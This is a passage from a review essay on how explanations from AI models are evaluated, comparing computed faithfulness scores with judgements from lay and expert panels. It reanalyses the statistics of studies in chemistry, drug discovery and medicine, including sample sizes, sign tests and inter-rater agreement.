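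The other experiment, on text, used HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and pick out the facts that support the answer. It ranks systems by how well their answers and supporting facts overlap with reference ones. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones, for instance on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the computed scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in the same order. The correlation between the ratings and the leaderboard's ranking score also declined as newer systems entered, and eventually turned negative. This decline fits Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once people start optimising for it.

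Only five people rated each system, so the decline could partly be noise. We also can't tell from this result which measure was at fault, because the ratings were lay participants' opinions. But it does show that the danger Herman described, of a field drifting towards whatever its evaluations reward, applies to computed scores as much as to people's approval.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap among professionals. In its study of working analysts, none of the standard computed criteria was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence, even after the researchers controlled for case difficulty and analyst experience. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used sparsity as their example of a property that researchers could count instead of running new studies, so the finding suggests that researchers would have to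 check its value again for each group of users. However, an analyst who feels less confident may be making better decisions.

### What happens when only faithfulness changes

Colin and colleagues compared whole methods, which differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided that problem in their forward-simulation study by drawing the highlights themselves. Each of their line graphs was a random walk of 200 points with one peak or one valley added over 30 of them. The simulated AI classified each graph by whether the added feature was a peak or a valley. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to know which one determined the class. Even a perfect highlight showed only where to look, and participants still had to work out what to look for there.

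Baer and colleagues made highlights less faithful by sliding them sideways, keeping their colour and smoothness the same. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw highlights at only one level of faithfulness. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right region | Participants | Average accuracy | Could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
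| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested both whether accuracy fell at all and whether they could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points, which is two extra mistakes in 20 graphs. They found a clear loss between 85% and 70%, in addition to the losses at 70% and 55% relative to perfect highlights. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of more than 10 points.

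They could rule out a 10-point loss in accuracy between 70% and 55% overlap. They took this as evidence of a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. But people who saw the 70% highlights were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by another ten. The experiment supports the claim that highlights with 70% overlap were nearly useless for this task, but it provides little evidence about whether understanding generally levels off.

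The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer highlights seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Of the 23 who did well with perfect highlights, only 12 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

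Participants judged their own understanding poorly. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although those groups did little better than guessing. Ratings alone would have made the bad explanations look moderately successful.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Faithfulness mattered, which supports using calculation to discard badly unfaithful explanations before involving people. But it was not enough, since more than half of the participants stayed below 80% accuracy even with perfect highlights. The experiment also doesn't show whether users would notice if a new method raised a faithfulness score by ten or fifteen points. Its percentages may not be comparable with a developer's deletion scores, because overlap with a known region is a different measure and the two need not agree.

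The design also depended on a known answer. Baer and colleagues could interpret people's mistakes only because they knew exactly how wrong each highlight was. The experiment combined human-subject studies with computed tests, and neither would have been very useful alone.

### Explanations that nobody acts on

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more bluntly that explanations rarely influence real workflows. They say researchers generate explanations and then discard them because nobody has specified what a user should do differently after seeing one. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, all of whom had used explanation methods, 13 reported trouble fitting explanations into their workflows and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only four had run a user study, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because the results matched their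 expectations.

The same survey contains evidence against the complaint, at least in its strongest form. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. These doubts are reasonable, but they would apply to a survey of 34 people however they had answered, so the claim that explanations rarely change workflows remains plausible but has not been well measured.

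Their proposal is more useful than the survey. They want studies to measure whether an explanation improves performance on a specific task, and they explicitly exclude asking whether users find it plausible, satisfying or faithful. They agree with Jacovi and Goldberg about ratings. They also want researchers to treat the usefulness of each computed score as a hypothesis. If stability (giving similar explanations for similar inputs) is supposed to help people find faults in a model, researchers should vary it and see whether people find more faults. If they do, researchers can then rely on the stability score, but only for that task.

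In a biochemical version, a laboratory might take molecules whose activity it has already measured and hide the results from medicinal chemists. The chemists choose which ones to make, using explanations that score high or low on some computed test. If high-scoring explanations lead to better choices across several series of molecules, the laboratory can use the score to screen new methods. If they don't, the score may still measure faithfulness correctly, but the laboratory has no reason to expect a better score to help its chemists. Moshkovitz and colleagues present such validated scores as a cheaper complement to human studies, not a full replacement.

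### Whether the findings apply to biochemists

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks involving animals, leaves, trivia questions and artificial graphs. Chemists should still not assume that a better score means a more useful explanation, because nothing about chemistry guarantees this. But the studies' specific numbers should not be applied to chemistry. For example, Baer and colleagues' results on artificial graphs don't show that chemists need highlights with more than 70% overlap.

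The largest difference is prior knowledge, which the experiments deliberately removed or balanced out. Chemists have a lot of it, and it could push the results either way. Someone who knows enzymes might dismiss a misplaced highlight as absurd, or might silently correct one that is slightly off to the nearest familiar mechanism. Baer and colleagues mention an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. That suggests expertise offers some protection, but the result would be less reassuring for a new kind of inhibitor, where the expert's expectations may be wrong.

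The leaf task is the closest of these experiments to an expert science. Its participants knew no botany, yet highlights helped them learn how the model sorted the leaves. Lay people can therefore sometimes test whether an explanation conveys a model's rule, even in a specialised field, though these participants could not have judged whether the rule was botanically sound.

Another gap concerns models that are wrong about nature. Baer and colleagues' AI was always correct, so a faithful highlight was also a correct guide to the task. McCloskey and colleagues' network had wrongly learned that a charged nitrogen was enough for binding, so a faithful highlight would not be a correct guide. A chemist shown that highlight might realise that the network was not using the ring, which would be extremely useful, or might assume that the highlight was faulty and go on trusting the prediction. Baer and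 colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which is probably the most valuable experiment of this kind for biochemistry.

The benefit of explanations also depends on the task. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of highlighted images, found that the highlights sometimes improve performance, but that null effects and even losses are quite common. Benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI. Colin and colleagues and Baer and colleagues tested how well people predict what a model will do, which is a task focused on the AI. Choosing a molecule is closer to a task focused on the image, so these two studies may overstate the benefit to chemists.

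Some studies with chemists measure changes in trust, which don't on their own show whether an explanation helps. *DISSOLVR* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a compound dissolves. Its developers showed 15 predictions to 22 chemists, seven of them professors. After the chemists read the explanations, their trust in the prediction rose in 23.6% of cases and fell in 10.3%. The developers rightly take this as evidence that the explanations are persuasive. Whether they are also helpful depends on which predictions gained trust, because a chemist who comes to accept a wrong prediction is worse off.

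*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) argues, as Pičulin and colleagues do, for involving chemists because explanations with good computed scores can be useless to them. In its study, chemistry experts answered 19 questions, each with atom highlights from several methods and two random sets mixed in. The random sets are a sensible control, because an expert who often prefers them is not telling the methods apart. But the study measured plausibility, meaning how well the highlights matched chemists' intuition, rather than usefulness.

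Experiments on performance are feasible with professionals. The developers of *HALO* (2026), an interactive system for generating scientific hypotheses, recruited ten medicinal chemists from nine drug-discovery laboratories and gave them timed tasks in improving a compound. Ten is a respectable number of such people and a small number for statistics. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The detectable difference grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size, so for two groups of five chemists with the same spread of scores it would be

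$$8.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{50}{5}} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points.}$$

That is well above the 16.5-point difference between perfect highlights and the worst ones in Baer and colleagues' experiment. A study of this size could detect a very large benefit but would probably miss a smaller one that was still worthwhile.

Researchers can learn more from ten chemists if each works both with and without explanations, because this removes differences in skill between people from the comparison. The two conditions would need different molecules, and half the chemists would have to start with the explanations. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment that showed everyone the same images first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve on the second attempt through practice alone.

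## Finding experts, and what lay participants can replace

Ten medicinal chemists is a small sample, but many studies in chemistry and biology rely on fewer participants. How far the results apply depends partly on who the participants were, how researchers found them and what they had to judge.

### Who took part

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) tested explanations for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. Its system, REx, finds paths through a graph of biological facts from a drug to a disease it might treat. One path from the chemotherapy drug vincristine to blood cancer goes through lymphatic cancer, which the drug already treats, and then through a gene associated with both cancers.

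Nunes and colleagues recruited two life-science graduates who were familiar with drug repurposing. The graduates saw ten randomly selected REx explanations, each beside one from an older method called MINERVA, and rated their satisfaction with both from 1 to 5. They could look up anything they needed. They sometimes gave different scores, but REx scored higher than MINERVA on all ten predictions. Nunes and colleagues do not report how they found the graduates or whether they paid them.

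Part of REx's advantage may come from the size of its explanations. It merges several paths into one diagram and adds the broader categories that the drugs and diseases belong to, so a reader who simply likes fuller explanations would also favour it.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, paid experts to judge written reasoning. Their language model, ether0, writes out a reasoning trace before it answers a chemistry question. Five evaluators each judged 15 traces at $10 a trace. Three had doctorates in organic chemistry, one had a doctorate in chemical engineering, and one was a doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. They marked their agreement on a five-point scale with three statements:

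- Genuineness: the trace contains no contrived or performative reasoning.
- Faithfulness: the model reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps of judgement.
- Exploration: the trace shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the scores that the reasoning was generally coherent and moved logically from the question to the answer. None of the three statements is about whether the chemistry is true. The evaluators could also check only half of the statement about faithfulness, because they could spot a missing step in a trace but couldn't tell whether the model relied on the steps that were there. Li and colleagues tested that reliance by altering the steps.

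In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, Narayanan and colleagues trained a version of ether0 that answers without writing any reasoning, and it did worse on most tasks. Reasoning therefore helps ether0, but the result doesn't show that any particular statement in a trace influenced an answer.

*Supporting Medicinal Chemists in Iterative Hypothesis Generation for Drug Target Identification* (Jeon, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2025) describes HAPPIER, a tool that helps chemists choose which protein a drug should act on. It maps how proteins interact and supplies AI-written explanations, with references, of how each protein might affect a disease. Fifteen chemists took part in what Jeon and colleagues count as three studies. Five described their work in interviews, and ten others tried a 30-minute task. Jeon and colleagues found the ten through online advertisements and snowball sampling,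 in which participants suggest further participants, and gave each a $100 gift certificate. The ten worked in different laboratories and had 4 to 23 years of experience, and four were doctoral candidates.

Ten participants listed proteins worth testing for a problem in Alzheimer's research, five using HAPPIER and five using existing websites. The HAPPIER users listed 9.4 proteins on average, and the others listed 2.0. The HAPPIER users were also more confident in their choices (4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.6). Nobody knows whether the choices were good. Jeon and colleagues estimated that laboratory validation costs about $1,400 per protein, so testing all 57 submissions would have cost up to $80,000, eighty times what they paid all ten participants.

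In a study of usefulness, the experts may cost less than the laboratory tests. Using proteins that a laboratory has already tested avoids most of the cost, and Jeon and colleagues plan to obtain such data.

### How far a result from two experts reaches

A sign test can show what the REx result supports. It asks how often such a one-sided result would occur if neither method were better and each comparison were a coin toss. For ten predictions that all favour the same method, the probability is

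$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{2}{1024} \approx 0.002$$

The factor of 2 is there because ten out of ten for MINERVA would have been just as striking. Nunes and colleagues picked the explanations at random, so the result is good evidence that the same two graduates would prefer REx on most other predictions from that graph.

Whether other experts would prefer REx is a separate question, with a sample size of two. If both experts favour REx, the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, because two experts picked at random would agree half the time even if experts in general were evenly split.

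Confidence intervals show the same difference. The graduates preferred REx on all ten predictions, which is compatible with their preferring it on as few as 69% of all predictions. Both experts preferred it too, but with only two of them, that result is compatible with as few as 16% of experts preferring it. To bring p below 0.05, a study would need six experts who all agreed, or nine with one who disagreed.

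One person's ten judgements all reflect that person's taste, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about experts. Pooling all 20 judgements would give a p of about 0.000002, which would overstate the evidence.

*DISSOLVR* treats ratings this way. Its 22 chemists and 15 predictions gave 330 ratings of explanation quality, with an average of 3.75 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.10. The paper reports that this average is 12.4 standard errors above the neutral score of 3, a figure that follows only if all 330 ratings are independent:

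$$t = \frac{3.75 - 3}{1.10/\sqrt{330}} \approx 12.4$$

In the worst case, each chemist gives the same rating every time, so there are only 22 independent ratings. The result is then about 3.2 standard errors, which is still convincing. The reported rise in trust, from 3.58 to 3.75, drops from 4.3 standard errors to 1.1, which could easily be chance. The true figures lie between these extremes, so the chemists probably did like the explanations, but the evidence that their trust rose is weaker than it looks.

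#### More experts or more explanations

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more experts and more explanations. Suppose every expert rates the same set of explanations from two methods, and the researcher averages the difference between the methods' scores. The standard error of that average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_p n_i}}$$

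where $n_p$ is the number of people and $n_i$ the number of items they rate. The three variances describe how much people differ in their overall preference, how much the methods' difference varies from item to item, and whatever variation remains. Extra items do nothing to the first term. If all three standard deviations are 0.8 points, a plausible size on a five-point scale, the results are:

| Experts | Items rated by every expert | Total judgements | Standard error |
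|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.64 |

Under these assumptions, five experts who rate four items each give as precise an answer as two experts who rate a thousand. Ten experts who rate two different items each, 20 in all, would lower the standard error further, to 0.36. But each item would have only one rating, so the researcher could not measure whether the experts agreed.

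The HAPPIER experiment had ten people but only one item, since everyone worked on the same protein, the same effect on the disease and the same drug molecule. Every HAPPIER user listed more proteins than any user of the older websites. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five separate the groups so completely, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.008. The result probably holds for similar chemists on that task, but it might be different for a disease with less published research for the tool to draw on.

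None of these calculations is possible if researchers don't report the panel's size. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* states that its participants all had at least a master's degree in chemistry, but its account of the study doesn't give their number or pay. The participants chose the new method most often for 14 of 19 molecules. The wins listed for all the methods add up to more than 19, so there must have been ties, which are more likely when few people vote.

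### Why experts are scarce

One reason is that expertise is narrow. Jeon and colleagues needed chemists who had worked on Alzheimer's projects. In *Large Language Models to the Rescue*, Sänger, De Mecquenem and colleagues (2023) asked experts to judge how an early version of ChatGPT explained scientific workflows, which are chains of programs that process research data. They recruited three experts in Earth observation and one in bioinformatics, so every conclusion about the biological workflows rests on one person's judgment.

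The shortage also affects less specialised fields. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) adapts explanations of task plans to different kinds of reader. Its evaluation included 15 AI experts and 13 non-experts but only four domain experts. None of them knew finance, so nobody could assess the explanations written for finance specialists.

A qualification also does not guarantee that someone can judge a particular item. The *DISSOLVR* chemists, all but three of them at PhD level or above, tried to place each molecule in one of five solubility ranges without the model's help. They chose the right range 17.9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing.

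They therefore can't have based their favourable ratings on knowing the right answer. The ratings may still have some value, because a chemist who can't estimate a molecule's solubility can recognise a false statement about its hydrogen bonds. But researchers should probably give every panel a short test of this kind before collecting ratings. If the experts do no better than chance, their approval is little evidence that the prediction is right.

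#### Time and money

Expert judgements also take time. The REx graduates could consult the literature for each explanation, which is sensible when a diagram makes a dozen factual claims but limits how many diagrams anyone will review. The chemists whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed said that choosing target proteins usually takes about a month, narrowing hundreds of candidates to between 5 and 20, but the experiment allowed 30 minutes. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise caution and hope to run a study lasting at least a week. A tool that speeds up the first half-hour might make less difference over a month, once chemists have had time to read the papers behind its suggestions.

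The cost of hiring experts limits these studies less than one might expect. The 75 ether0 trace evaluations cost $750. Narayanan and colleagues also paid four experts $10 a question to answer up to 200 chemistry questions each, as a human baseline for the model's accuracy. That baseline could have cost up to $8,000, more than ten times what they spent on judging the reasoning. The final stage of training alone used 384 high-end processors for four days. A project of that size could have afforded several times as many trace evaluations, so the small number partly reflects its priorities.

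#### Experts who are close to the work

When specialists are hard to find, researchers tend to ask people they know or people who already know the material. Sänger and colleagues took their workflows from the experts' own work, and the bioinformatician had written one of the two biological workflows. The person who wrote a workflow is the most likely to notice an error in an explanation of it, but is badly placed to judge whether the explanation would help someone who doesn't already know what the workflow does.

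A separate problem is that participants may know the researchers. Many of the papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed don't report whether participants knew the researchers. Jeon and colleagues advertised online to reach a wider range of institutions, which helps. Snowball sampling helps less, because people usually recommend others who trained in similar places and think in similar ways.

### Where lay and expert judgements match or reverse

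The scarcity of experts would hardly matter if lay participants ranked explanations as experts do, but researchers seldom check this. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a survey of studies on explanations in recommender systems, found 61 that recorded participants' prior experience. Only 17 of these analysed whether that experience changed the effect of the explanations.

The clearest reversal comes from psychology. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the original experiments, in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Each kind appeared with and without a piece of neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. The first of several groups of participants consisted of 81 novices.

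*Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that experts thought irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse. Non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that contained it, and the increase was largest for bad explanations. A biochemical equivalent would be to say that a molecule inhibits an enzyme because it blocks the enzyme's activity, and then add a remark about the enzyme's crystal structure. A chemist would see that the remark explains nothing, but a lay participant might take it for the mechanism.

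When lay participants in these studies compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they usually picked the good one. They went wrong when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. Lay participants might therefore be able to detect circular explanations in biochemistry too, as long as both versions contain the same amount of technical detail. That condition is hard to meet when the explanations come from two different AI systems, which rarely write in the same style.

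Features other than technical detail can also distract people. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that label the phenomenon without adding information. Any of these preferences could lead people to favour a large diagram such as REx's over a single path, whatever the quality of the biology. The graduates in Nunes and colleagues' study had relevant training, but the study's design did not rule out the same preferences in them.

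#### Layout and format

Lay participants look more suitable for questions about presentation. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) cites biological research in which novices created and evaluated graph layouts as effectively as domain experts. This makes sense because anyone can see whether lines cross or labels overlap without knowing what the labels mean.

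The same paper's own experiment, which compared explanations in text with explanations drawn as graphs, is less encouraging. Participants with high expertise understood the text better, while non-experts showed no such difference. Researchers who tested only non-experts would have concluded that the format didn't matter. An earlier study had found that lay users did better with text, so the result for lay people isn't settled. The choice between a graph and a paragraph depends on what readers already know how to read, though it may seem as much a matter of presentation as arranging a graph well.

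*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes another comparison, in which participants predicted either forest cover, which they knew little about, or whether an offender would reoffend, which they knew more about. The task strongly affected which explanation methods worked. The survey attributes this to expertise, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so this design isolates the effect of knowledge less well than giving the same explanations to two groups with different levels of knowledge would.

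The survey also reports that people who are new to AI gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. If so, a lay panel's ratings would tend to overstate what the panel had learned.

#### Students as a compromise

Researchers often use students when they can't find specialists, assuming that a student's judgement falls between a lay person's and an expert's. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The study recruited people without expertise across its questions, showed them AI answers that were sometimes wrong, and grouped the results by how well participants knew each problem.

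People who knew how to solve a problem could check the answer without an explanation. People who had no idea how to solve it judged answers better when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the answer. For the unsure group in between, a short summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful explanation because it made them especially likely to accept a wrong answer.

The order of the formats therefore changed with participants' knowledge, but not steadily as knowledge increased. A second-year biochemistry student reading a rationale about a kinase would probably be in the unsure group, knowing enough to follow the argument but not enough to find the mistake. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test biochemistry, but it suggests that researchers should test what student raters know instead of relying on their year of study.

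### Tasks designed for people without expertise

The best defence of using lay participants is that researchers can give them an artificial problem that nobody knew beforehand, so there is no need to compare them with experts. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, and they differ mainly in whether one pair of legs sits further in or further out along the body. Participants could learn this difference within minutes.

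Sixt and colleagues also made the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks vary with the species, so that a neural network could use those features. They then changed one feature at a time to see how it affected the network's answers. Moving the legs reversed 41.7% of the answers, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. They could then ask 240 participants which features mattered to the network and check the replies against these results.

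Some participants saw only 50 pictures sorted by how certain the network was about each. Others saw one of two more elaborate explanations. One grouped pictures by a visual concept the network had apparently learned and highlighted the relevant regions. The other used counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to show what would change the network's answer. The sorted pictures worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some features more accurately.

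Using experts would not have improved this test, because its subject had no experts. The test also kept prior beliefs about the subject out of the results, and participants could give a wrong answer. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues had instead asked whether the network was fit for use, and people said yes even when they knew it was biased.

In a chemical version, researchers could plant a rule in a set of molecules, as McCloskey and colleagues did, then redraw the atoms as coloured beads and ask lay participants which beads the model uses. If an explanation method can't convey a simple rule under these conditions, there is little reason to test it with chemists. Success would be weaker evidence, because the beads carry no meaning, whereas a chemist who sees a highlighted nitrogen also thinks about its charge, its neighbours and recent compounds that contained one.

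Findings on explanation length show how much can carry over from such tasks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment in which 100 participants worked with explanations of different sizes. People were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables or contained more separate ideas. This seems to contradict the evidence that people prefer longer explanations. The results probably differ because people had to use the explanations in this experiment but only had to judge them in the other studies.

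The finding that extra ideas slow people down probably applies to chemists too. But the number of ideas in an explanation depends on the reader, so a count for lay readers does not hold for chemists. "A hinge-binding amide" is one familiar idea to a kinase chemist and at least three new ones to anyone else. A developer could reasonably use a lay study to compare two arrangements of the same facts, but not to learn how many facts a chemist can handle.

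Researchers can first test whether lay participants can replace specialists for a particular question. They could give the same 20 pairs of explanations to a large lay group and to six or more specialists, then compare which explanation in each pair the two groups prefer. If the preferences match, the lay group can assess further explanations of the same type. Specialists would still need to check a few pairs from each new method, in case its explanations have a feature that impresses only the lay group, such as irrelevant technical detail.

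## How far experts agree, and on which criteria

A lay panel can stand in for specialists only if the specialists agree with each other. They agree much more on some criteria than on others, and the published figures are easy to misread.

### Chemists judging molecules

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pharmaceutical chemists who judged molecules without AI explanations. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that showed chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked them to pick one from each pair. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa, was 0.40 and 0.32 in two preliminary rounds. Some pairs appeared twice, and chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices was higher, with a kappa of about 0.6 in both rounds. One chemist repeated every choice, while another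 had a kappa of 0.16 in the second round.

These figures roughly indicate where the disagreement came from. For choices between two options, kappa is close to the ICC for a single rater, so it can be read approximately as a share of variation. In the first round, about 40% of the variation in choices was common to the chemists. Another 20% (0.60 minus 0.40) was stable personal preference, which a chemist repeated but colleagues didn't share. The remaining 40% was inconsistency, with the same chemist choosing differently when asked again. In the second round, the corresponding shares were 32%, 27% and 41%. Chemists may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

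Choung and colleagues suggest that when neither molecule was clearly better, chemists fell back on personal experience. The chemists' choices still had enough in common for a model to learn from. The team then collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists and trained a model to predict which molecule a chemist would prefer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score rose from 0.6 with 1,000 choices to 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising at that point.

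In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists which of about 4,000 fragments they would be willing to develop. Fragments are small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. At least 75% of the chemists agreed on only 313 of the fragments (8%), and 265 of those agreements were rejections.

Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that the chemists' limited agreement was mostly about bad fragments. They rule out a general tendency to reject, because chemists on average accepted 45% of fragments. But even a slight tendency to reject produces a large excess of rejections among fragments on which at least 75% of chemists agree. If all 19 chemists had accepted 45% of fragments at random, about 3% of fragments would have reached that threshold, and nine in ten of those would have been rejections. The chemists did agree more than expected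 by chance, but the excess of rejections is not good evidence that they agree more easily on bad fragments.

Part of the disagreement was about how strict to be. Individual chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of the fragments. Those who said they were picking only the best accepted 13% on average, and those who said they were excluding only the worst accepted 61%. A chemist from each group could rank the fragments in the same order and still disagree on whether to accept about half of them.

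Kutchukian and colleagues built statistical models of each chemist's choices and found that the arrangement of rings was the most common deciding property. But of two chemists who both relied on it, one favoured molecules with one or two separate rings, while the other rejected those and favoured certain sets of three fused rings.

The chemists also described their own criteria poorly. They reported using about eight properties on average, but one or two were enough to model most chemists' choices. One chemist listed several properties but left out size, which mattered most in that chemist's selections. Chemists may have considered more properties than the models needed, since molecular properties tend to be correlated. Even so, the properties that chemists named were not systematically related to the ones that predicted their choices.

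Neither study showed chemists an explanation, so their figures don't directly apply to explanations. Many of the claims in an explanation are factual, whereas deciding whether a fragment is worth developing is a question of strategy. The studies do make it likely that chemists who attend mainly to rings will find highlighted rings more convincing than their colleagues do, so plausibility ratings will partly reflect the rater. They also suggest that a chemist's account of why a molecule looks promising is a doubtful standard for a model's explanation, because it may not even describe the chemist's own reasoning.

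### Experts judging what an AI produced

Disagreement between raters also limits what a comparison of AI and human work can show. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthEx, a system that plans how to build complicated molecules found in nature. Expert chemists rated its key steps alongside steps from published human syntheses, without knowing which were which, and judged the two comparable.

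A finding of no difference is weaker evidence when the raters disagree with each other. Noisy ratings make any two sets of items look more alike, so a study with such raters is more likely to find no difference even if one exists.

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research "skills", ready-made instructions and analysis modules for AI agents, improved AI-written research. They work for the company that publishes the package. The agents had to plan and carry out an analysis to find a set of genes whose activity predicts whether lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts, who did not know how each output had been produced, scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7. The 12 outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 and the nine made without it averaged 5.11, a difference of 0.39 that might be noise.

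The two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 on average, and their ICC was −0.15. Yao and colleagues rightly treat the gain of 0.39 as a reason for a larger study and not as a confirmed result. Comparing the gain with 0.67 overstates the problem a little, though, because 0.67 is the disagreement about single outputs, and much of it cancels when the scores are averaged over 21 of them. The confidence interval for the gain, −0.04 to 0.90, is a better guide, and it means the package may have done nothing or may have helped considerably.

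Yao and colleagues also recruited four biomedical reviewers who were familiar with medical research but were not specialists in this kind of analysis. Over all outputs, these non-experts favoured the package by 0.26 points, roughly in line with the experts. For individual AI models, the two groups often parted ways:

| Model | Gain according to experts | Gain according to non-experts |
|---|---|---|
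| GPT-5.4 | +1.25 | +0.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.00 | +1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

Across the six models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, so the non-experts' ranking would not have helped predict the experts'. Each row is based on three or four outputs, and another run could easily reorder the models. Yao and colleagues' explanation for Kimi is still plausible. The package may have made Kimi's output more readable and better organised, which the non-experts rewarded, without fixing the problems with evidence and validation that the experts cared about.

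Neither group checked whether the proposed genes made biological sense, so a well-organized plan built on a weak set of genes could have scored well with both.

### Agreement by criterion

A single figure for agreement can hide large differences between criteria. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise the evidence for six treatments of blood disorders. Two haematologists scored the 24 summaries on six criteria. The kappa in this table measures their agreement, giving large disagreements more weight than small ones. The last column gives the average scores of the lowest-rated and highest-rated models.

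| Criterion | Kappa | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.76 | 2.83 to 4.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 1.92 to 3.92 |
| Completeness | 0.52 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Hallucinations (scored from 1 to 4) | 0.36 | 1.92 to 4.00 |
| Coherence | 0.35 | 3.33 to 4.33 |
| Clarity | 0.14 | 3.67 to 4.42 |

The ranges suggest that the haematologists agreed less about clarity than about accuracy because the four models, which all wrote fairly clearly, differed far less in clarity. The lower agreement therefore need not mean that clarity is a matter of taste.

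This doesn't explain the figure for hallucinations, which are statements the model made up. The models differed widely on that criterion, and whether a cited trial exists is a matter of fact. Both haematologists gave Claude's six summaries a perfect score, so all their disagreement concerned the other three models. Rubinstein and colleagues attributed the low agreement to subjectivity and to how well each reviewer knew the literature. Familiarity seems the more likely cause. A reader can catch a fabricated trial only by knowing the real ones or looking them up, and two specialists in the same disease may know different ones. If so, a fully qualified reviewer could miss a nonexistent interaction cited in a biochemistry explanation.

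Rubinstein and colleagues also report that experts agreed less about newer drugs, for which the evidence is still changing. For talquetamab, kappa was −0.125 for accuracy and 0 for relevance. But for elranatamab, another recent drug, it was 0.7 for accuracy and 1 for relevance. Each value comes from only four summaries, which is too few to show whether experts agree less about newer science, though the idea is reasonable.

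### How averaging changes the figure

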